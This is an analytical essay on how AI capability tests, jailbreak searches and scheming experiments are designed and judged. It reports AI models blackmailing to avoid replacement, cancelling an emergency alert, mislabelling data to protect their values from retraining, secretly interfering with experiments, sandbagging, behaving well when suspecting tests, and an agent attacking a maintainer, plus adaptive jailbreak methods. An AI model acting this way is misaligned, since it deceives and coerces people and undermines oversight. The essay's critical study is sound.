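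Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst the model itself might do in use, including behaviour it didn't show in tests. The techniques are much the same, but there is no human attacker to compare the testers with. The developer instead has to list the reasons the model might have underperformed and rule each one out. The model might sandbag, be averse to harmful tasks, or imitate how a person would do a task when it could do better another way. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants, so training them to copy the humans could have made them worse.

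Developers can address these problems by prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. That training probably removes a general aversion to harm, because the aversion would show up in many training tasks. It is less likely to remove sandbagging that occurs only on a few important tests.

The developer can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, but this corrects sandbagging only if the model sandbags during the training. Suppose a developer trains the model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags only on a task about secretly cooperating with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the training won't correct the sandbagging.

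If a sandbagging model failed only a few tasks, those failures would look odd beside its other results, and if it failed many, ordinary training would be more likely to remove the behaviour. This helps testers only when they know roughly how well the model should do. They may have no idea for unfamiliar tasks, such as fooling a program that monitors the model's internal signals.

The distinction fits Barnett and Thiergart's view that testers will find it harder to cover what a model might do on its own than what a human attacker might do with it. It also affects which criticisms matter. Evidence that a clever user can double a model's hacking score undermines a claim about what attackers could do, but has less bearing on whether the model would hide its abilities, which even testers more skilled than any attacker might miss.

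### Stein-Perlman's criticism of the 2025 reports

The best-known criticism of how companies carry out these steps is *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman's main complaints were that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used weak elicitation and did not explain why their results, which were often high, showed that the models were safe.

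The clearest example of weak elicitation involves RE-Bench. Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for an earlier version, often called Sonnet 3.6, on part of the benchmark. METR had already got 0.51 from the earlier version on the same tasks. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic had noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that this was because Anthropic had done less elicitation, perhaps for a good reason, and wanted the company to explain.

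In another example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic were still reporting results from single attempts at such tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten attempts and count a task as passed if any succeeded, because it thought a developer could probably turn a 10 percent success rate into a much higher one. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so the number of attempts allowed greatly affects s, the chance that the test reveals the ability.

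The most extreme case involved tests of hacking skill that Meta had designed. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman still did not think the model was dangerous. Meta's test did not support its conclusion, although the conclusion may have been right.

Stein-Perlman called these examples "cherry-picked", because the companies disclosed too little for a systematic comparison. They show that underelicitation happened and could be severe, but not how often it happened. The complaint about missing explanations applies to more of the reports and may be more serious, since better elicitation doesn't help readers who don't know which score would count as dangerous.

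OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its model o3 did so well on one of its four biology tests that the test was nearly too easy to be useful. On the other three, its models matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still placed o3 below its "High" threshold and did not explain what result would have put it above. Its Deep Research product solved 70 percent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises without internet access, but OpenAI did not state what percentage would be dangerous. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice biology tests but gave no human scores for comparison.

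One reader of the post defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that the tests did not require a model to remember things over long periods or to learn as it worked, so a model could pass them and still be of little practical help. On this view, underelicitation matters less, because even a perfect score would not prove danger. The reader admitted that this could not explain why Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous but not the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 4. Someone who argues that high biology scores do not show real ability to help an attacker also cannot cite those scores as proof that the model will help honest biologists.

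### What companies commit to in writing

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks, and these set out how the companies intend to test their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their organisation, SaferAI, separately scored how companies plan to elicit their models' abilities and who may check the results.

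| Commitment | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Justify elicitation methods and match them to likely attackers | OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic and Microsoft 75%; five companies 0% |
| Allow for later improvements such as fine-tuning and scaffolds | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Seven of the 12 at 10% or less |
| Repeat tests at set intervals | Anthropic, 100% | Seven of the 12 at 10% or less |
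| Let outsiders repeat the tests | Anthropic, 50% | OpenAI 25% |
| Let outsiders report findings without interference | None above 0% | All 12 at 0% |

The leading companies scored higher for elicitation than they did overall, where Anthropic's 34 percent was the best score. Scores for thresholds were lower, and no company scored above 25 percent for defining numerically the capability level at which it would need stronger safeguards. This supports Stein-Perlman's complaint about missing explanations.

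The scores measure what a company has written down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. OpenAI can score 90 percent for its description of elicitation and still deserve criticism for giving a model one attempt at a research task. A company that scored zero may do careful tests that its framework doesn't mention, although outsiders then have no promise to hold it to.

### Fine-tuning a model to be as dangerous as possible

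OpenAI put far more effort into one test in August 2025, when it was preparing to publish the parameters of its gpt-oss model. Once the parameters were public, OpenAI could not withdraw the model. Anyone could remove its safety training or fine-tune it for an attack, so tests of the model as released would have missed much of the danger.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to do an attacker's work, using a method they called "malicious fine-tuning", and described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in an environment where it could write and run code.

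The resulting models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. Gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This was human-bounding elicitation, in the Redwood Research post's terms, and few attackers could have matched OpenAI's training staff. It is much stronger evidence than failure on a few prompts. But it tested what people could do with the methods of mid-2025, and outsiders can keep applying newer methods to a published model for years.

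The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. If OpenAI had been wrong to place o3 below High, doing worse than o3 would not have shown that gpt-oss was safe. More effort in eliciting capabilities could not make up for an unexplained threshold. The comparison with other open models avoids this problem because it concerns how much gpt-oss adds to existing dangers, but it requires similar elicitation effort for all the models compared. Testers who fine-tuned only gpt-oss would overstate its contribution.

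### Where developers have stopped claiming inability

Around the same time, developers began to release some models without claiming that the models lacked a dangerous ability. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the product as High capability in biology and turned on the matching safeguards.

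OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capability changed similarly. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, written before the release, OpenAI said that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments it could not rule out "Critical" capability, a level above High. By the launch in September, it was more certain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its protections and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to selected testers.

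Anthropic sells one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Both have the same parameters, so the model inside Fable can do whatever Mythos can. The case for Fable's general release therefore depends on the safeguards.

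| Date | Model or product | Danger | Developer's conclusion | Main support for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 | Biological weapons | Close to High, but below it | Inability |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biological weapons | High assumed without definitive evidence | Safeguards |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | Biological weapons and hacking | Below High even after malicious fine-tuning | Inability |
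| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Critical | Safeguards and restricted access |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hacking and biological misuse | Needs strong safeguards | Safeguards |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Novel biological or chemical weapons | Below the higher of two thresholds | Inability |

Once a developer accepts that a model has an ability, its safety argument no longer depends on whether tests underelicited that ability. The developer must instead show that its safeguards work, and if testers find no way past them, the search may have been too weak.

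### The inability claims that remain

Developers still claim that their models lack the capability to cause the most severe harms. Anthropic uses a lower threshold, CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one, CB-2, for new ones. In its September 2026 system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic accepted that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and kept the CB-1 safeguards in place. It concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not reached CB-2.

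Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which people worked with the model on harmless stand-in problems. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. The results pointed in different directions:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
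- Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model.
- No report, including those from earlier exercises, had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often misjudged how new an idea was and which technical details mattered.

The participants' opinions are the weakest of this evidence, since the programmers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower. The low feasibility scores are the best support for Anthropic's conclusion. But the teams also reported "significant operational issues" with the product and its tools, which were not necessarily the model's fault. METR's guidelines would class a failure caused by a broken tool as spurious, and a determined group of experts would have time to get its tools working. These problems may have lowered the feasibility scores only slightly.

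Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, since a reader could not otherwise have raised the objection. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. Stein-Perlman had made the same complaint 17 months earlier. A policy change may partly explain this. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy as putting less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include more kinds of evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to tell which failed test mattered.

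Another inability claim concerns harm that the model might do on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". The limitations it lists include the possibility that these abilities are stronger, and that models recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. This is the problem of generalization-bounding elicitation, because a model good at acting covertly might also be good at hiding that ability from testers.

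Anthropic's argument also relies on its claims that it has found no bad tendencies likely to cause great harm, that severe hidden ones are very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage from many of them. If the tests of covert ability turned out to be weak, the argument could no longer rely on inability, and the other claims might weaken too, because a model that can act covertly is harder to monitor. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low instead of very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

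### What outsiders can check

METR, an outside tester, also tested Mythos 5.1 and, according to Anthropic, reached findings consistent with the company's own assessment. This agreement is stronger evidence if METR used different methods, because two groups using the same weak scaffold would miss the same abilities.

METR has also examined how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. A company's daily work is in one respect a better test than a benchmark, because skilled staff use the models for months and have strong reasons to get the most out of them. But outsiders can't see most of the results. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers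 move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

METR had a similar difficulty in its earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, which relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own research tests. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of either assessment can learn whether a well-informed outsider was persuaded, but they can't estimate s for themselves.

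According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to three. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Better elicitation would not settle this dispute, because both sides accept that the models help a great deal but disagree about how much help should count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic had revised both this threshold and the one for novel weapons in its August report, so readers comparing its conclusions over time have to check whether the model or the threshold changed.

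Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are increasingly hard to test. When a model solves nearly every task in a set, its score no longer shows how far the model is from a higher threshold.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested an alternative that needs almost no elicitation: companies could set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks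 in using it as a limit.

Measuring a model's loss requires no prompt or scaffold, so a poor choice of either cannot cause underelicitation. But the measurement does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they break into networks. A limit on loss could therefore slow development without relying on models failing capability tests, but a model that performs poorly by this measure might still be dangerous after further training.

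### Whether companies apply two standards

OpenAI is the best case for testing the charge of a double standard, because it has publicly rejected an outside study of AI failure and published many tests for dangerous capabilities. It objected that the Mount Sinai triage study used single messages with a forced answer, which did not resemble real use. If the same principle applies to danger, OpenAI's own tests should resemble what a capable attacker would do.

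The gpt-oss study did this by fine-tuning the model, because OpenAI assumed that attackers would. The decisions on ChatGPT agent and Astra also fit the principle, since OpenAI declined to treat a lack of proof as evidence of safety. Each of the three cases required OpenAI to put in research effort, add safeguards or restrict a product. They count against the claim that OpenAI demands realistic tests only when a result embarrasses it.

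The evidence from early 2025 is less favourable. OpenAI gave its models one attempt at AI research tasks, although a real user could make several and keep the best. It later criticised the triage study for a tighter restriction, a prompt that forbade even one question, whereas a single attempt at a research task can include many steps and corrections. Still, both tests leave out something ordinary users have, and in the research tests this could make a model look safer.

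OpenAI's treatment of o3 in biology is a different case, because o3 did not fail. OpenAI had high scores and concluded that the real danger was lower than they might suggest. A year later, it had a low score in health and argued that real performance was better than the score suggested. The two positions are compatible, since a test can overstate or understate how a model performs in real use. But both favoured keeping a product available, and OpenAI did not publish evidence linking the test to real use in either case. It can fairly be criticised for how it supports its conclusions, but this does not meet the definition of a double standard given at the beginning, which requires two failed tests of comparable effort.

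OpenAI complained that the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted its model's reasoning. The same fault in a hacking test would make a dangerous model look weak, so critics can hold the company to a more exact standard. OpenAI should check for this fault in its tests for dangerous capabilities and publish the effect of any correction there too.

Anthropic changed how it used two of its danger tests. It planned to allow ten attempts at research tasks but later reported one. When it assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, was no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the benchmark's threshold, without repeating that warning. Stein-Perlman allows that some such changes may have had good reasons. But both changes made it easier to conclude that a model was safe, so Anthropic owed its readers an explanation, regardless of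 its view of studies in which Claude does badly at useful work.

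## Red-teaming searches that find nothing, and findings called contrived

In a capability test, the reassuring result is that the model fails at the task. When developers rely on safeguards, failure is instead the worrying result. A successful red-teaming attack shows that the safeguards can fail, and developers offer a search that finds no such attack as evidence of safety.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. If they search the next system and find none, that should therefore change few minds about whether one exists. Suppose a reader is 99 percent sure that one exists, and the search would find it nine times in ten if it did.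 By the formula given earlier, the reader should still be 91 percent sure after the search fails. Red-teaming is more useful for measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes than for showing whether one exists.

### How testers record their effort

The UK AI Security Institute measures red-teaming effort in hours of expert time. It searched two systems released six months apart for universal jailbreaks that worked on requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same red team later took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

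These times don't carry over from one danger or system to another. The institute often found jailbreaks much faster for requests outside biology, even on the same model, and some recent systems could be jailbroken with basic, publicly available methods. Models with published parameters were especially hard to defend. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted.

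Developers also pay outsiders to search. Anthropic invited people to break a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours, 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defined as one that got detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Anthropic then held a public challenge in February 2025, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

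| Search | Recorded effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, earlier system | 10 minutes of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute, later system | Over 7 hours of expert time | Universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 people, over 300,000 chats in a week, $55,000 in prizes | One universal jailbreak |

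The two Anthropic programmes had different rules and tested different versions, so the second doesn't prove that the first group missed something. But it shows that many hours of testing can guarantee little. If successes came at a steady rate, 3,000 hours without one would suggest a rate below about one per 1,000 hours, by the rule of three. However, the participants averaged only about 16 hours each, and many may have tried the same ideas. A specialist could find more in seven hours than volunteers would in hundreds.

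The definition of success matters too. A participant who got nine of the ten answers would have counted as a failure, although nine answers might help an attacker a great deal. Readers therefore need to know that definition, as well as the testers' skill, budget, access to the system and knowledge of its defences.

An average success rate can't replace this information. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. That is a large improvement against a mixture of attacks, but an attacker can discard the ones that fail and reuse one that works.

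### Defences that passed weak tests

In the 2010s, image recognition researchers learned to distrust searches that found nothing. They had discovered adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. A model could classify a picture as a gibbon when it still looked like a panda to people. Many groups proposed defences, tested them against existing attacks and reported success.

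The defences often failed against tests designed specifically for them. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more, even though the developers had tried to adapt their tests to their own defences. Researchers came to expect adaptive testing, in which testers know how a defence works and tailor their approach to it.

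Research on language models repeated the pattern. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The original figures may have been accurate for the attacks used, but they were little evidence of how well the defences would work against an attacker who responded to them. Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluations should assume an attacker who adapts and spends considerable resources.

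Giving an attacker even a few more attempts can change the result. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared defences on a fixed set of attacks and then allowed the attacker ten attempts. Attack success rates rose by 8 to 40 percentage points. On one model, the fixed test had also ranked two defences in the wrong order.

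A search that finds nothing is more convincing when the same testers have defeated similar defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to nine defences for protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A separate program that checked the model's answers before the user saw them leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. The failed defences served as positive controls because they showed that the attacker could find leaks. The result covers only that attacker and task, and a known secret is easier for a program to recognise than dangerous advice.

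Defenders can object that few real attackers have the skill or budget of these researchers. That is a fair reply if the defenders claim only to stop casual misuse. It is weaker when the attacker is a determined group, or once someone publishes a method that others can copy.

### How much a successful attack shows

A successful attack proves that a safeguard failed, but the failure may be minor. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it and its sister model, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and Fable did not return until July 1.

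Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the bypass worked but disputes its importance. It reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is a good reply because outsiders can repeat the comparison on publicly available models. But it concerns the harm in the reported case, and a comparison on a few flaws cannot by itself show what else the technique might have unlocked.

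Anthropic also wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The public had had access to the model for only about three days by then. Specialists were still testing it, so most of the evidence for that statement has to come from their work.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale for grading such findings in cybersecurity. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure is graded as only informational. One that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would score zero now that every scanner can. Reviewers may raise the calculated grade but not lower it, which makes it harder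 for a developer to play down an embarrassing result.

### The blackmail experiments

Critics can also dismiss a successful search by saying that the testers forced the result. Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments, published in June 2025, are the best-known target of this complaint. In the main scenario, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

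Anthropic's researchers use "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model pursues its own motivation against its user's instructions. They set out to find such behaviour and to show that it was not limited to Claude. In a more extreme scenario, the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that set-up "extremely contrived", according to Fortune.

The most thorough methodological criticism came a month later in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the evidence is too weak for strong claims either way, but does not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

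Their comparison begins with Washoe, a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of Nim, the chimpanzee mentioned earlier, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in research on scheming:

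- It relies heavily on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 deceived a worker it had hired online, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model.
- Many studies lack a hypothesis and a control condition. One study of cheating at chess counted some merely unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game.
- Researchers rarely say what would distinguish scheming from following instructions.
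- They describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when a simpler description would fit the results.

The third point applies most directly to the blackmail scenario. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways for the model to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the experiment shows models can behave harmfully but reveals little about how often they would do so elsewhere. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly but wouldn't necessarily hurt anyone offstage.

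They also suggest checking whether a frightening story makes an ordinary result look sinister. If a model gets two conflicting instructions about shutting itself down and wavers between them, critics may call this resistance to shutdown. Researchers could give it equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result probably reflects confusion about instructions rather than a drive to survive.

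### Replies to the charge of contrivance

Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* summarises Anthropic's defence, which is that it would not want Claude to blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic situation. Safety training is supposed to prevent such behaviour, so a case where it doesn't is a failure worth studying. Mowshowitz adds that many real events would look just as fake. A model that behaved badly whenever a situation looked fake could therefore do harm in a real one.

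This reply establishes a flaw in the training but leaves open how often the behaviour occurs. Summerfield and colleagues anticipate a related defence, that anecdotes are good enough when the concern is the worst case. They respond with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be an honest mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating.

Later work met some of their demands. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) included an experiment with proper controls. The researchers showed Claude models transcripts in which another Claude had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and asked them to label whether that Claude had complied. The correct answer was always no. The researchers changed only what they told the models would happen to the labels.

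| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" examples will train refusals out of future models | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" examples will be the ones discouraged | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Since the transcripts stayed the same, the difference must come from the stated consequence. This is much better evidence about the cause than a single alarming transcript. The amount of misbehaviour also depends heavily on the set-up. When the researchers defined compliance more strictly, the first figure for Mythos Preview fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, largely because the model now declined to give a usable label in most cases. Refusing was allowed, so the clearer question produced a real improvement in behaviour.

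The researchers also chose transcripts involving values that Claude tends to defend, so lower rates for other companies' models don't show that those models would label honestly when their own values were at stake.

The same problem affected a scenario in which an AI agent disagreed with an experiment it was supposed to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, another model did so once, and the other ten models never did in 20 runs each. But Lynch and colleagues had refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, so other models might have misbehaved in a scenario refined on them. A model that never interfered in 20 runs could also plausibly have a true rate as high as 14 percent.

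Gemini may have behaved as it did because it suspected a test. It stated this suspicion in 12 of the 20 runs and interfered secretly in seven of those, compared with four of the other eight. There were too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in the original scenario, but the rate rose to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signals that it was being tested. Because this intervention is artificial, 7 percent is not an estimate for ordinary use, but it is a reason to doubt that the earlier zero showed the behaviour was gone. Newer models may also have read about the scenario during training, so Anthropic's later experiments used models whose initial training ended before the company published it.

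### "This can happen" and "this is likely"

One contrived case can prove that a model is able to blackmail someone without being told to. To estimate how often it will happen, researchers also need to know how often similar situations arise, and nobody has measured that. The experiment found a blackmail rate of 96 percent in its scenario. Suppose, with otherwise invented figures, that people hold five million conversations a day with AI agents and that one in a million resembles the scenario. At the 96 percent rate, about five cases will occur each day. If only one conversation in ten billion resembles it, there will be about one case every five or six years.

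Lynch and colleagues describe a case outside the laboratory in which a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected a change proposed by an autonomous agent. The agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed. This makes it harder to argue that models pressure people only in invented stories, but one incident can't show how common such behaviour is.

Someone can consistently accept any amount of effort to show an ability but object to the same effort when it produces misbehaviour, because of the earlier distinction between capability and propensity. Changing the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts helps testers find an ability, but it can alter the tendency they want to measure, just as starving someone until they steal bread doesn't show that they are a thief. The UK AI Security Institute can therefore press for stronger elicitation in capability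 tests while its researchers criticise contrived tests of scheming.

The best reply to the charge that a finding is contrived is that safety claims often cover more than ordinary conditions. If a developer claims that a model will not blackmail people, a single case of blackmail refutes the claim, however strange the circumstances. An attacker may also create strange circumstances on purpose, in which case testers who do the same are reproducing part of the danger they are measuring. And with enough users, some will create such circumstances by accident.

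People use the objection inconsistently when they hold different results to different standards. An enthusiast who treats the best of many attempts as proof that AI does a programmer's job reliably cannot dismiss the blackmail results merely because the researchers searched for them. A critic who attributes the programming result to hand-tuned software should not present the 96 percent blackmail rate as a forecast of how often AI agents will blackmail their employers.

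Summerfield and colleagues reject the idea that the danger of scheming justifies accepting weaker evidence for it. They think judging evidence by the importance of its conclusion encourages groupthink and would damage the field's credibility. A developer could still reasonably restrict an agent's access to email after seeing the blackmail results, because the precaution is easy to take and doesn't require believing that blackmail is likely.

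## Rules for elicitation effort that could bind both sides

Many people who study dangerous capabilities think that claims of safety should require stronger evidence when the stakes are high. A rule that bound both AI's critics and its defenders would have to specify how much effort must go into eliciting a capability before anyone relies on a model's failure to show it, and whether that amount depends on the stakes.

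Testers could make the greatest possible effort every time. They could match their effort to that of the people the claim is about, or put in more when a mistake would do more harm. They could also choose any level of effort, as long as they disclose it fully and show that the test could have detected the ability being tested.

### Maximum effort in every test

Under a rule of maximum effort, neither developers nor critics could stop testing at a convenient point, such as after one weak prompt that produced the low score they wanted. If a model still failed after experts had tried everything they knew, s would be as high as current methods can make it.

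METR (2024) comes closest to this position. Its guidelines advise testers to do as much elicitation as they can and to use the best-performing version of the model they have. But METR aims to measure only what a moderate amount of effort could reach, and it lets testers forecast part of the gain instead of achieving it. At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

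METR had good reason not to require maximum effort, because testers can always try another tool or another round of training. Such a rule would also favour developers, since usually only they can remove a closed model's safety training or fine-tune it without limits. If failures counted only after such work, developers could dismiss nearly every outside study of failures. Maximum effort is also the wrong standard for claims about ordinary use, since patients who ask a chatbot about chest pain, for example, don't fine-tune it first.

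### Effort matched to the people in the claim

Under a matching rule, a study of whether a chatbot helps patients would use messages like those patients write and allow exchanges like those they have. A claim that criminals can't misuse the same chatbot would need tests by people as capable as the criminals.

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to elicit abilities to the level that matters for their purpose, which need not be the upper limit. It also recommends scoring every model's answers the same way but allows different prompts for different models, because a poorly suited prompt shows little about what a model could do with a better one.

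It is hard to decide who the relevant people are and what they can do. According to the AI Security Institute, attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the abilities of hostile governments are classified. Claimants can also choose the group that suits their argument. A critic might test what beginners can get from a model and then write about what "AI" can do, while a developer might assume that every attacker is a lone amateur.

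The matching rule gives testers no target when they assess what a model might do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart think testers would have to get close to the model's true limit in that case. The matching rule is almost as demanding for a model whose parameters are public.

### Effort scaled to the cost of a mistake

Testing takes time and money, so it makes sense to spend more of both where a wrong answer would do more harm. A wrong answer about a weapon, for example, usually matters more than one about a homework helper.

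*Declare and Justify*, also by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes a similar rule, under which development of a high-risk system should stop unless the assumptions behind its tests, including that elicitation was adequate, hold "with very high probability".

However, people disagree about the stakes as much as about the models, so this rule may only replace one dispute with another. A critic of medical chatbots can point to patients who might die after bad advice, and a developer can point to patients who might die because they got no advice. Knowing the stakes also doesn't tell testers what kind of effort to make, and a hundred extra hours with an unsuitable prompt would add little.

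### Any level of effort, disclosed and checked

Disclosure doesn't require agreement about the right amount of effort. A small team can comply, and readers can judge whether the test suits their own purpose. Positive controls make the disclosure much more useful. Readers who know that the same method recovered nine of ten planted abilities can begin to estimate s, which they can't do from a list of prompts alone.

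The main objection is that a weak test remains weak after full disclosure. The Mount Sinai group published its prompt, but readers could not tell how much the format mattered until other researchers varied it. Disclosure can also be dangerous, because a developer that publishes the best way to get weapons advice from its model helps attackers. Another objection is that planted abilities may be easier or harder to recover than natural ones.

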